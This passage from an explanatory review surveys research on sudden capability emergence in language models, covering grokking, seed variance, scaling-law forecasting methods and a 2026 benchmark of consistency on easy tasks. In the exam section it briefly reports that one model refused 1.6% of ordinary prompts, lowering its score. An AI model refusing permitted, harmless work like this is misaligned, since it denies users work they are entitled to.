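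To test whether the change in attention caused the new skill, the researchers recorded a model's attention patterns just after it had acquired the skill and inserted them into the copy saved just before. Changing up to 16 heads recovered most of the gain in the probability of the right token. The earlier copy could already do much of the remaining computation but lacked the right attention patterns. The new patterns were enough to bring out the skill early, though the result doesn't mean that any 16 heads would work, because the researchers had chosen those with the largest effects.

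They also intervened during training, on an artificial problem where they knew the correct pattern. A network read 16 random bits and predicted 16 more, each of which depended on whether the sum of three particular input bits was odd or even. Normally the loss on each output bit stayed flat and then fell suddenly, and the order in which the bits improved changed with the seed. When the researchers biased the heads towards the correct input bits, the network learned almost immediately, without the plateaus. On a second problem with much longer sequences, networks made no progress in 10,000 steps without the intervention, but with it the plateau lasted only about 100 steps.

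This is good evidence of a cause, but only for simple skills and models under half a billion parameters. The researchers say they don't know whether it extends to more sophisticated abilities. They also found that the same model could master different prompts for one task at different times. A benchmark averages results over thousands of questions, so its score may rise gradually even when the model improves suddenly on each one.

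### Grokking

The clearest laboratory example of sudden learning is grokking, in which a small network memorises its training examples and only much later learns to answer new ones. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, discovered it in networks of about 400,000 parameters. One network learned division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock with 97 hours. It trained on half of all possible problems and got nearly all of those right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, accuracy barely improved until step 100,000 and approached 100% only near step 1,000,000. Anyone who had stopped training at step 50,000 would have reported that the network could memorise the training problems but not solve new ones.

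Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happened inside such a network during the wait. Their network learned addition modulo 113 and grokked with all five seeds they tried. It represented each number as a rotation around a circle and added numbers by combining the rotations. The researchers then measured how well the network performed using only the components behind this method, and how badly it performed without them. Both measures changed steadily before accuracy on new problems jumped. The jump came as weight decay, a part of training that shrinks parameters, removed the memorised answers. The network had therefore been learning gradually before its test accuracy rose suddenly, but the researchers could construct their measures only after they had understood the finished method.

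All five of those networks succeeded, but the seed matters more closer to the limit of what a network can learn. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) trained a transformer with only 11,856 parameters to give the last digit of a × b + c × d. When the training set contained 8% of the possible problems, none of ten runs learned to answer new ones. Four of ten did at 20%, and all ten at 30%. A researcher who ran each setting once would have seen a sudden jump from failure to success, at either 20% or 30% depending on luck.

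Even a change in rounding, smaller than a change of seed, could decide whether a run succeeded. Ootani changed the number of processor threads, which affects only the order in which the computer adds numbers and so how it rounds them. This flipped 49 of 300 runs between success and failure, without a detectable change in the overall success rate. Ootani's first single-run comparisons had suggested that the thread count controlled grokking and that graphics processors suppressed it, but both effects disappeared with more seeds. Randomness matters less away from borderline cases. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), which covers ten set-ups with five seeds each, reports that the time to grok typically varied by about 8%, rising to 18% for a set-up near the boundary.

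Grokking does not transfer directly to large language models. As *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) points out, these models train on most of their text about once, so they have little chance to memorise a fixed set of examples and then keep training on it. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) redefined the delay in terms of which phrases a model had already seen, and observed delayed generalisation in five areas of grammar. This makes the comparison with grokking more plausible for simple linguistic skills, but it is not evidence that mathematical reasoning appears in the same way in a large model.

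### Many small jumps and one smooth curve

In the quantization model of Michaud and colleagues, a network either has or lacks each of many discrete skills and learns the most frequently useful ones first. To derive a smooth scaling law, they also assume a power law in which the k-th skill helps on a share of the text proportional to k^(−(α+1)), where α is a positive constant.

Suppose that learning a skill lowers the loss from b to a wherever the text calls for it. The loss that remains after n skills depends on how often the text calls for the others. Adding up k^(−(α+1)) for every k above n gives approximately n^(−α)/α, so

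L(n) ≈ a + (b − a) · n^(−α) / (α · ζ(α+1)),

where ζ(α+1) is a constant that makes all the shares add up to one. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the size of the model, and the loss follows a power law in size. Michaud and colleagues measured an α of about 0.083 in Pythia models. At that value, halving the gap between the loss and its floor takes about 4,200 times as many skills, so each new skill barely moves the total.

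Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial dataset of 500 small puzzles, some far more common than others. The loss on each puzzle stayed flat and then dropped, while the average over all of them fell smoothly as a power law. In real text, the loss on some tokens dropped at a single model size, but on most it improved at several. This is consistent with the idea if predicting such a token takes several skills. They concede that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation, and say that discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption.

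They also warned that an apparently sudden drop might be noise from a single run, and suggested training several seeds at each size to check. Zhao's and Baherwani's experiments partly fill this gap, and on their tasks individual runs did tend to either have a skill or lack it. But both teams chose tasks where they had reason to expect jumps, so their results cannot show that everything a model learns is discrete. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, searched more broadly. They grouped examples by how their loss changed during training, and found breakthroughs in both arithmetic and English that the overall loss had hidden.

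The seed studies conflict with a strict version of the model, in which frequency alone sets the order of learning. If seeds change which skills a network learns and when, frequency can at most determine how likely each outcome is. Michaud and colleagues suspected something similar when their results for networks of different sizes were noisier than those for different amounts of data. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports another problem with the model, which predicts well how loss falls with the number of parameters but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps.

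### From small models to large ones

PaLM, the largest model in the 2022 catalogue, had over 1,300 times as many parameters as the largest Pythia model that Baherwani and colleagues studied. Training a model of that size many times would be extremely expensive. The evidence on models with a few billion parameters is mixed.

Most benchmark scores vary little between seeds. Most of the Pythia runs that Baherwani's team used came from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which found only two outliers among fifty runs, both with sudden spikes in their loss. For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten models with 7 billion parameters that differed only in their starting parameters. The standard deviation between runs was under one percentage point on all but two tests, both of which had fewer than 200 questions. For comparison,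 if half the runs had scored 25% on a test and half 60%, the standard deviation would have been about 18 points.

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) also reports stable results, with average scores between 54.0% and 54.5% for three runs of a 3-billion-parameter model. By contrast, *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy varied greatly across eight runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, even when the runs used the same data in the same order.

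Average scores can be stable across training runs even if luck affects which individual skills each run learns. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the answers that models trained with different seeds gave to the same questions, on a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was about 0.5 at the end of training, so runs with similar scores often got different questions right. Some of those differences must come from near-guesses rather than from skills that one run had and another lacked.

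The 7-billion-parameter models also stopped training too early to show whether the timing of a jump in MMLU scores is a matter of luck. After 210 billion tokens, all ten still scored at chance on MMLU in its standard format. When Madaan and colleagues trained a single 13-billion-parameter model for longer, its MMLU score jumped at around 800 billion tokens, on a continuous measure as well as on accuracy. A set of runs that continued past that point could have tested whether luck determined the timing.

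Experiments on small networks may also overstate the role of luck, because small networks are harder to train well. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tried many combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, at each model size. Only 7.9% of combinations came close to the best achievable loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. These figures concern settings rather than random seeds, but a network trained with poor settings may well be more sensitive to its starting point. Some of the failed runs in the small experiments might have succeeded with better tuning.

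The specific thresholds and success rates shouldn't carry over to models thousands of times larger, because simple skills such as copying a string become reliable well before that size. The pattern more plausibly repeats with harder skills, where whether a model learns each one is uncertain near the smallest scale at which it can be learned. Small and large transformers use the same attention mechanism, which gives some reason to expect this, but nobody has shown it for the abilities that forecasters care most about. If the pattern does repeat, one large model's failure would be weak evidence about what other models of its size can learn. For instance, a single run of GPT-3 cannot show whether its failure on Word in Context was typical of models with 175 billion parameters.

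Developers can also reduce the role of luck. In the MMLU experiment, adding more exam questions to the training data was enough to make every run learn the format. An unlucky run might therefore delay an ability in one company's model without delaying it much across the industry. When several companies train models of similar size, the first success will probably come earlier than a forecast based on the typical run.

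## Attempts to predict an ability before it appears

A forecast is useful to a developer or a government only if it comes before any model has the ability. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) makes this a research standard. A method counts as predicting emergence only if researchers fit it solely to models that still score near chance, and then check the prediction against stronger models.

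Many published fits fail this standard. The usual approach fits a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts flat, rises and levels off, to test scores plotted against training computation. But the rest of the curve is hard to infer from the flat part. Suppose four models of increasing size score 25%, 26%, 25% and 26% on a test with four options. A curve that turns upward at ten times the largest model's computation fits these scores about as well as one that turns upward at ten thousand times. Adding a fifth model that scores 40% greatly narrows the range of plausible curves, but by then the ability has appeared. According to *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2025), earlier methods usually include models that already show the ability in the fit.

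OpenAI had the same advantage when it predicted some of GPT-4's task performance from models trained with a thousandth of the computation. Snell and colleagues point out that those smaller models had already begun to improve on the tasks. OpenAI kept its method secret, and Berti and colleagues note that the company acknowledged some abilities remained unpredictable.

A method can meet the standard and still benefit from hindsight. Researchers nearly always test their methods on abilities they know larger models have, so the method only has to predict when the ability will appear. A real forecaster also has to judge whether it will appear at all.

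### Counting rare successes

A model that scores zero on an ordinary test may still succeed once in fifty thousand tries. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured such low success rates in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. In their method, PassUntil, a model answers the same question repeatedly until it has produced one or two correct answers or made about 100,000 tries. The researchers then divide the number of correct answers by the number of tries.

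To extrapolate, they assume that the success rate of a model with N parameters is exp(−c·N^(−α)), where c and α are positive constants. This follows from the earlier argument about answers that need every token right. Under this formula, the negative logarithm of the success rate shrinks by the same fraction each time the model doubles in size. If the rate starts at 0.001% and that fraction is a fifth, three doublings raise the rate to only 0.3%, at which a model would usually get every question wrong on a 100-question test. After ten doublings, the rate is 29%.

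Hu and colleagues trained two series of models on different data, fitted the formula to the models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and predicted the scores of a 2.4-billion-parameter model. Their most detailed version fitted each question separately, partly using the loss on the correct answer.

| Test | Predicted success rate | Actual success rate | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming), first series | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
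| HumanEval, second series | 4.40% | 4.28% | 2.9% |
| Date Understanding, second series | 0.352% | 0.346% | 1.7% |
| Emoji Movie (naming a film from emoji), second series | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

The 0.05% figure in the paper's abstract is the best of the four. The others are also good, but the extrapolation was short. The target model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the largest model in the fit and used about 2.6 times the training computation. The target model also succeeded less than 6% of the time on every test, so the experiment predicted small success rates from smaller ones and did not reach the steep part of the curve.

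The formula failed on five of eight BIG-bench puzzles in which the examples in the prompt follow an unusual pattern. Success rates on those five rose faster than the formula allows, which Hu and colleagues call accelerated emergence. They did not predict these curves, but they could fit them afterwards by assuming that a model has two mechanisms for solving the puzzle and that the faster-improving one takes over in larger models. They also proved that needing several reasoning steps cannot explain the acceleration. If each step follows the formula, the hardest step increasingly holds back the whole task, so progress slows. A forecaster therefore can't be sure that large models will follow the formula just because small ones do, since a mechanism that contributes almost nothing in small models may dominate in large ones.

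PassUntil also doesn't work on multiple-choice tests, where a model that knows nothing is right a quarter of the time.

### Bringing the jump forward

Snell and colleagues made small models show an ability early by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on examples of one task. After fine-tuning, test scores began to rise at a higher loss, meaning in weaker models, than when the models were only given a few examples in the prompt. With more fine-tuning examples, scores began to rise at an even higher loss.

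"Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning" describes each model's score as B + A·max(E − L, 0), where L is the model's loss before fine-tuning, B is the score from guessing, A is a slope and E is the loss at which scores start to rise. It then fits E as k·(log D)^α + C, where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, α and C are constants. Setting D to the few examples in an ordinary prompt predicts the loss at which the ability will appear without fine-tuning.

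The researchers fitted their prediction using copies of the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model saved at different points in training. None of these copies did meaningfully better than chance when prompted. They then checked the prediction against the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions. On all four tests, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true one, measured in loss. To see how early the method would have worked, the researchers removed the most-trained copies from the fit. The method could predict an ability that needed 4.3 times as much computation as the most-trained remaining copy on MMLU, 3.9 times on the GSM8K maths word problems, 2.3 times on a grammar test called CoLA and 1.9 times on CommonsenseQA.

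This is good evidence that researchers can predict emergence from models that lack the ability. But a factor of four is small compared with the 43-fold gap in computation between the two largest Gopher models.

Snell and colleagues also made a forecast they could not check, because they had no LLaMA 2 model larger than 70 billion parameters. On APPS, a difficult programming benchmark, the LLaMA 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters solved 0.04%, 0.04% and 0.16% of the problems. The method put the threshold at a loss 0.15 lower than the largest model's. They calculated that a LLaMA 2 model would need about 325 billion parameters to reach it, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. Their criterion for success is lenient, because if reducing the loss by 0.15 takes more than four times as many parameters, an error of 0.1 could put the required size off by a factor of two or more.

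Nobody knows why the method works. Fine-tuning might speed up a change inside the model, or it might bring out an ability that was already there. Snell and colleagues warn that it may help less with tasks that require a model to combine many skills, such as acting as an agent. Berti and colleagues describe an alternative that avoids fine-tuning by looking for simpler tasks whose scores correlate with later performance on the emergent one. Its developers found emergent abilities harder to predict than others, but still somewhat predictable.

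### Pooling public models

A single model family usually has three to five sizes, too few to fit a curve reliably. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) instead pooled the scores of 77 public models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks. They then used principal component analysis, which finds a few underlying factors behind many correlated measurements. One factor accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models, and three accounted for about 97%. Ruan and colleagues interpret the three as general ability, reasoning and programming.

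In Ruan and colleagues' model, each factor rises in proportion to the logarithm of training computation, and model families differ only in how efficiently they turn computation into ability. A score on a harder task is a sigmoid function of the factors. Within each family, computation explained over 90% of the variation in the main factor. Using only models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, they predicted how stronger models would do on several tasks known for emergence. They also predicted GPT-4's scores on two agent benchmarks from models weaker than GPT-3.5, and they published their fitted formulas in advance so that others could check them against future models.

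The method is less of a forecast than it appears. The researchers excluded models by overall strength, so some of the remaining ones may already have had the ability. Wu and Lo list the work among studies that usually include models past the threshold. The GPT-4 prediction also relied on GPT-4's own scores on simpler benchmarks. This is useful to someone who has a new model and wants to predict its score on an expensive test. Someone forecasting a model that does not exist yet would first have to guess its scores on the simpler benchmarks, or how efficient the new model family will be.

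### Wrong answers on multiple-choice tests

Many of the best-known examples of emergence come from multiple-choice exams, where performance is unusually hard to predict. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced the reason through each step of the scoring.

A model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, and the probability it gives the right answer rises fairly steadily with training computation. On a multiple-choice test, the scorer discards everything except the listed options, rescales their probabilities to add up to one, and marks the model right if the correct option has the highest. Suppose a small model gives the right answer 2% and the most likely wrong option 1%, while a larger model gives them 4% and 5%. The larger model is twice as likely to write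 the right answer, but the scorer marks it wrong.

Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much different scoring methods weaken the correlation between score and training computation, using twelve benchmarks and five model families. They calculated this correlation for each question across the models in a family. On ARC Challenge, a science exam, it was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when they used the raw probability of the right answer. After they rescaled the probabilities over the listed options, only 40% of questions exceeded 0.75, and switching to accuracy reduced the share further. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns. The Brier score, which had made improvement in some emergent abilities look smooth, did not restore the correlation.

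A forecaster therefore has to predict how the probability of each wrong option will change, as well as that of the right one. Schaeffer and colleagues think scaling laws for wrong answers might be possible, because the probabilities of right and wrong answers tend to change together as computation grows.

Wu and Lo found that a flat average score could hide progress. They tested 56 models on MMLU and sorted its 14,042 questions into ten groups by how badly the weaker models did on them. As models grew, performance on the hardest questions fell and then rose, while performance on the easiest rose, fell and then rose again. Over part of the range of model sizes, the opposite trends roughly cancelled out and the average stayed flat. It began to climb at about the point where performance on the easy questions started to recover.

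One of the hard questions asks which way heat "doesn't flow" according to the second law of thermodynamics. The right answer is "cold to hot without external energy". Smaller models gave this answer an average probability of 18%, the lowest of the four options, and gave 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right without the word "doesn't". A model that has learned some physics but overlooks the negation can do worse than one that guesses at random.

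Wu and Lo make forecasts by dividing the questions into three groups by difficulty and fitting separate curves to the easiest and hardest groups, using only models below the threshold. They then average the two curves and convert the result into accuracy. On MMLU, this method predicted the later rise, which an ordinary sigmoid missed. The plotted curves run to 10²⁴ operations, roughly thirty times the level below which Wu and Lo count MMLU models as small. The forecast extends further than Snell's, but the evidence is weaker because Wu and Lo located the threshold by hand, from plots that included the later rise. They also used their knowledge of what shapes to expect when they chose a fifth-degree polynomial for the easy questions and a second-degree one for the hard questions. A fifth-degree polynomial can turn sharply up or down just outside the data, so a forecaster without that knowledge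 would have had little reason to trust it. The method has worked only on multiple-choice tasks, and Wu and Lo doubt that every emergent ability follows the pattern.

### How many tasks are predictable

Successful predictions on a few chosen tasks don't show how often the same methods would work on other tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. On 18 of them (39%), performance followed a simple curve as the models' loss fell. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped, showed no trend or was too noisy to classify.

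The trend could also depend on details that seem unimportant. Performance on CommonsenseQA changed direction in one research group's experiments but followed a clean curve in another's, which differed in the number of answer choices and other small details. In another comparison, measuring loss on computer code instead of web text changed which of two training datasets appeared better for a question-answering task.

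The 39% figure can depend on which models are tested. On one yes-or-no test, a trend that was missing in a narrow range of models appeared in a wider one. The figure is also based on how well curves fitted existing results, not on how often forecasts succeeded. Even so, it means a forecaster shouldn't assume that a new task will scale smoothly just because others have.

Poor training may cause some of the irregularity. In 2026 work on small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues fitted a scaling law for loss to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with 268 million. When they tried only four combinations of training settings at each size, they could see no scaling law. With 64 combinations the law was visible but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it was accurate. Even then, small errors in the fit grew as they extrapolated further. They also rely on evidence that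 models trained on the same data have the same abilities at the same loss, but they acknowledge that researchers often cannot predict what those abilities will be.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) forecasts a model's accuracy from how well it predicts each token of an expert's written solution, rather than from general loss. One measure is whether the expert's token was among the model's top five choices. A model that can't solve a problem alone may still recognise the right next step. The researchers fitted curves to the first 80,000 training steps of a 7-billion-parameter model and predicted its accuracy on ten tests at step 1.4 million, after about 18 times as much training. The typical error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for predictions from loss and 5.5 from computation.

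This is a substantial improvement over a long range, though it comes from a single training run. The errors ranged from 0.1 points on MMLU to 6.9 on OpenBookQA, a science test where the prediction from computation was almost exact. The researchers did not require the early copies to score at chance, so the result doesn't meet Snell's standard. They also did not try to extrapolate accuracy on difficult reasoning tests.

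### Warnings during a training run

A developer could watch a model during training for signs that an ability is about to appear, instead of predicting what a larger model will do. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried this with a skill described earlier, in which a model uses a pair of attention heads to continue a repeated sequence. The head that tracks previous tokens usually forms first, so researchers already know an early sign of this skill.

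Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, changing only the seed. The models learned to continue repeated sequences between steps 5,650 and 7,400. An alarm that went off when the first head formed gave a median warning of 975 steps, about 15% of the training time before the skill appeared. An alarm based on training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning. Howe then applied the rule, unchanged, to new runs. The skill appeared within the predicted 300-step window in all ten runs of a wider network and in nine of ten runs on a new language.

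Changing the learning rate or the batch size (the amount of text the network processes between adjustments) more than doubled the delay between the alarm and the skill. Across 80 runs, the skill appeared at about 1.19 times the step of the alarm. A prediction range based on this ratio was right for all five runs at another learning rate.

The study is unusual in measuring false alarms. Howe created runs that could never learn the skill, by removing all repetition from the training data or by giving the network only one layer. The simple alarm did not go off in these runs. Howe then designed a language in which tracking the previous token was useful for another reason, and the simple alarm went off in all ten runs that could not learn the skill. A combined alarm also required early signs of copying in the network's output, and it produced no false alarms in 33 such runs. With 33 runs, the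 true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 9%.

Howe also checked seven public models from the Pythia and OLMo families, with up to about a billion parameters. The early sign came before the skill in all seven. But each set-up had only one public training run, so Howe could not use these models to test whether the sign predicts differences between seeds.

The method is better suited to predicting a known skill in a new run than a skill that no model has had. Howe needed completed, successful runs to learn how long the delay would be, and had to know which attention head to watch. Nobody knows an equivalent early sign for most abilities that worry developers. A company training one very large model also has no similar runs to compare it with, and no runs in which it has blocked the ability.

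### Training and reasoning after the main run

Most of these methods measure scale by pretraining, the main run in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further, for example to follow instructions or to produce answers that pass an automatic check. The usual compute estimate, six operations per parameter per token, leaves out this post-training. Two models with the same pretraining therefore count as equal in scale, even if post-training has taught one to solve problems the other cannot. In Snell's experiments, a few hundred examples were sometimes enough to make a failing model beat chance, so post-training can change the scale at which an ability appears.

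Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, try to account for post-training by predicting the best score developers are likely to reach from a given amount of pretraining. They used results from about 7,000 models released between 2022 and 2026, and for each of six benchmarks fitted a curve that 98% of post-trained models should fall below. They then tested the curves on models released in the following months. On four benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of 98%. A curve drawn far too high would also pass this test, but a second measure that penalises such curves was stable too.

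The curve for MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems, kept rising. In a separate analysis by number of parameters, the estimated ceiling for 13-billion-parameter models on this test rose from 3% at the start of the period to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that depends more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. Post-training does not account for all of these gains, because developers also pretrained later models of the same size on more and better text. But Zhang and colleagues found that models without post-training were already close to the ceiling on MMLU-Pro and far below it on MATH Level 5. A forecast that ignores post-training will therefore probably be less accurate for mathematical reasoning than for knowledge.

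Their method only partly solves the problem. The main tests covered later models with amounts of computation already in the data, so they provide little evidence about much larger training runs. A new post-training technique would make models score above the curve, and researchers would know to redraw it only after the gain had happened.

Computation at answer time causes a similar problem. A model can reason at length before answering, or produce many answers and keep the most common one or one that passes a check. Hu and colleagues found that small models could solve most questions on two difficult BIG-bench tests if they had 10,000 tries at each question. If a model succeeds on 1% of independent tries and a reliable checker can recognise a correct answer, a hundred tries give a 63% chance of success and five hundred give 99%. The model and its training computation stay the same, so a forecast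 has to specify how much computation the model may use to answer.

Ruan and colleagues offer a partial solution. Using models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, they predicted how much step-by-step reasoning and choosing the most common of several answers would improve stronger models. This approach works only for techniques that forecasters can already try on weak models, so it could not have helped anyone forecasting before researchers discovered step-by-step prompting.

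## Testing strong models on easy tasks

Giving a model a hundred tries improves its chance of success only if somebody can pick out the right answer. When a company has a model read thousands of delivery notes, nobody checks each one, so the model has to be right every time. Most benchmarks measure whether a model can solve a hard problem at all. Kelly and colleagues at Google built *Humanity's First Exam*, published in November 2026, to measure how consistently models solve problems that take most people about a minute.

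### Sixteen tries at an easy task

The exam has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family has an original prompt, which Kelly and colleagues call a "seed" (unrelated to the random seed of a training run), and three variants that need the same skill and are meant to be equally difficult. One family uses pictures of coloured lettering. In the original, the model has to name the colour of the second letter of each word. The variants use the third letter of each word in a neon sign, the vowels in a phrase, and the second consonant of each word on a whiteboard. Of the 136 families, 79 include images and 57 are text only, with tasks such as sorting a list or following a formatting rule.

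The researchers ran each model six times on every prompt and summarised the results with two measures. One is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k tries is right. The other is pass^k, the chance that all k are right. If c of the n recorded tries were right, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Suppose a model gets a prompt right on five of six tries, so its single-try score is 83%. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six tries. Every choice includes at least one right answer, so pass@4 is 100%. Only five of the 15 choices have all four answers right, so pass^4 is 33%.

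A family's score is the product of pass^4 for its four prompts, which gives the chance that all 16 tries succeed, four on each prompt. If the model in the example never misses on the other three prompts, its family score is also 33%, even though it got 23 of 24 tries right.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The five with the best family scores got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when all 16 tries had to succeed. The table shows those five and four of the others.

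| Model | One try | All four tries on a prompt | All 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |
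| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

Small differences in single-try scores become large when one miss fails the whole family. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra in the first column and 29.4 points behind in the last. Refusals also count as failures. Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6% of tries, and its family score would have been 4.4 points higher without those refusals.

A model can get a low family score because its answers to the same prompt vary from one try to the next, or because it gets certain prompts wrong every time. GPT-6.2 Astra lost points mostly for the second reason. It failed about eleven of the 544 prompts nearly every time and was very consistent on the rest, so its pass@4 of 97.9% was almost the same as its score on one try. GPT-6 Luna was much more erratic, and four tries raised its score from 74.8% to 85.4%. Averaged over the 18 models, inconsistent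 answers and repeated failures each accounted for about half of the shortfall.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that when leading models fail these tasks, it is rarely because they lack the underlying ability. They note that the top models solved nearly every family at least once in 16 tries. This is a lenient standard, because a model that can read the neon sign but never the whiteboard still passes. The distribution of failures is better evidence. A model that lacked a skill would fail all four prompts in a family, but failing one prompt only weakly predicted failing the others. When one of the top 12 models had any failure in a family, it usually got the other three prompts right on all six tries. So the models usually had the skill but could not apply it to every picture or wording.

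Models from different companies often failed on the same prompt. In one family of four spatial reasoning prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, and 78 of the 108 tries at it were wrong, while the other three prompts caused only 11 failures combined. An unlucky training run can't explain this, because the companies trained their models separately. Either the models share a weakness or the question is flawed, although this family had passed a manual check for ambiguity. If the models share a weakness, using one company's model to check another's will catch fewer mistakes than if their errors were independent.

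Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Only 58% of the prompts include images, so vision was a weak point even after allowing for the mix of questions. The most common problems were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). An AI model, Claude Fable 5.2, labelled the errors, so these shares are approximate, but labels from a second company's model gave a similar visual share of 72%.

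More reasoning before answering helped much less with images than with text. Switching Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort raised its family score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. A forecaster who expects extra computation at answer time to fix simple mistakes should therefore expect it to fix some kinds much sooner than others.

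### How easy and how typical the questions are

The researchers ran five earlier models on each original prompt four times and kept the prompt only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. They applied a similar filter to the variants, using seven models. The original prompts therefore did not have to be very difficult for the earlier models, but the filter removed every task that those models always got right, which probably includes most easy tasks. A score of 97.8% on this exam therefore doesn't mean that the model gets about one in fifty everyday questions wrong. The exam is better suited to comparing models and finding weaknesses than to estimating how often a user will see a mistake.

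The filter also makes progress look faster than it was, because the researchers chose the prompts partly to expose failures in the earlier models. GPT-5.5, one of the five models used as filters, had a family score of 51.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not used as a filter, is a fairer baseline. It scored 54.2%, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Sol, scored 86.9%. The models' consistency on these tasks is improving quickly, though it lags behind their performance on a single try.

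To check that the tasks were easy for people, four people independently answered each original prompt, using only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. They were right 90.8% of the time on the 136 originals in the final exam. Twelve of the 18 models scored higher on a single try, although their scores also cover the variants. Kelly and colleagues found originals and variants about equally hard for the leading models, so including the variants probably makes little difference to the comparison.

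The human score of 90.8% is also somewhat inflated. The researchers dropped any original that fewer than three of the four people solved, then calculated the score from the same answers. Before this and a later quality check, the figure was 80.3%. A reviewer attributed nearly all the mistakes to the people rather than to faulty questions.

Nobody tested whether people could get all 16 tries in a family right. If a person had a 90.8% chance on each try and the tries were independent, they would get all 16 right about 21% of the time, a lower rate than 17 of the 18 models achieved. People's mistakes are not independent, though, and a careful person might do far better. So we can't conclude from the exam that the best models are less reliable than people on these tasks.

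It does provide good evidence that people and models find different things hard. People did worst on the mathematical and rule-following prompts (76%) and best on vision (84%), while the models averaged 98% on the first category and 83% on the second. The human percentages include prompts that the researchers later dropped, so the two sets are not directly comparable, but the order is reversed. Across 19 narrower categories, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64. People were least accurate on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects was among the easiest tasks for people and the hardest for models.

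The exam allowed no tools, so it doesn't measure tool use, which benchmarks of computer use test directly. Tools would probably fix some of the text errors, since a short program can reliably sort a list or count letters, but they may help less with images. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test on scientific images, models could run code and use tools to inspect the images. The best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, got 103 of 161 tasks right on all three tries. These tasks are much harder than counting mugs, so the result can't be compared with the exam's scores. But Artificial Analysis found that more inspection did not reliably help. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task as GPT-6.1 Sol and scored about the same (60% versus 59%).

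### Famous puzzles made easy

Easy questions can be particularly difficult for a model when they resemble hard ones it has seen before. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* by changing a few words or numbers in 97 well-known puzzles so that the answers became obvious.

In one of the original puzzles, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? After each meeting, the difference between any two colours' numbers either stays the same or changes by three. For all the chameleons to match, two of the colours must both reach zero, so the difference between them must start as a multiple of three. The differences here are 2, 2 and 4, so the answer is no. The altered version has 15 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon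 chameleons. The answer is then yes, because each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon.

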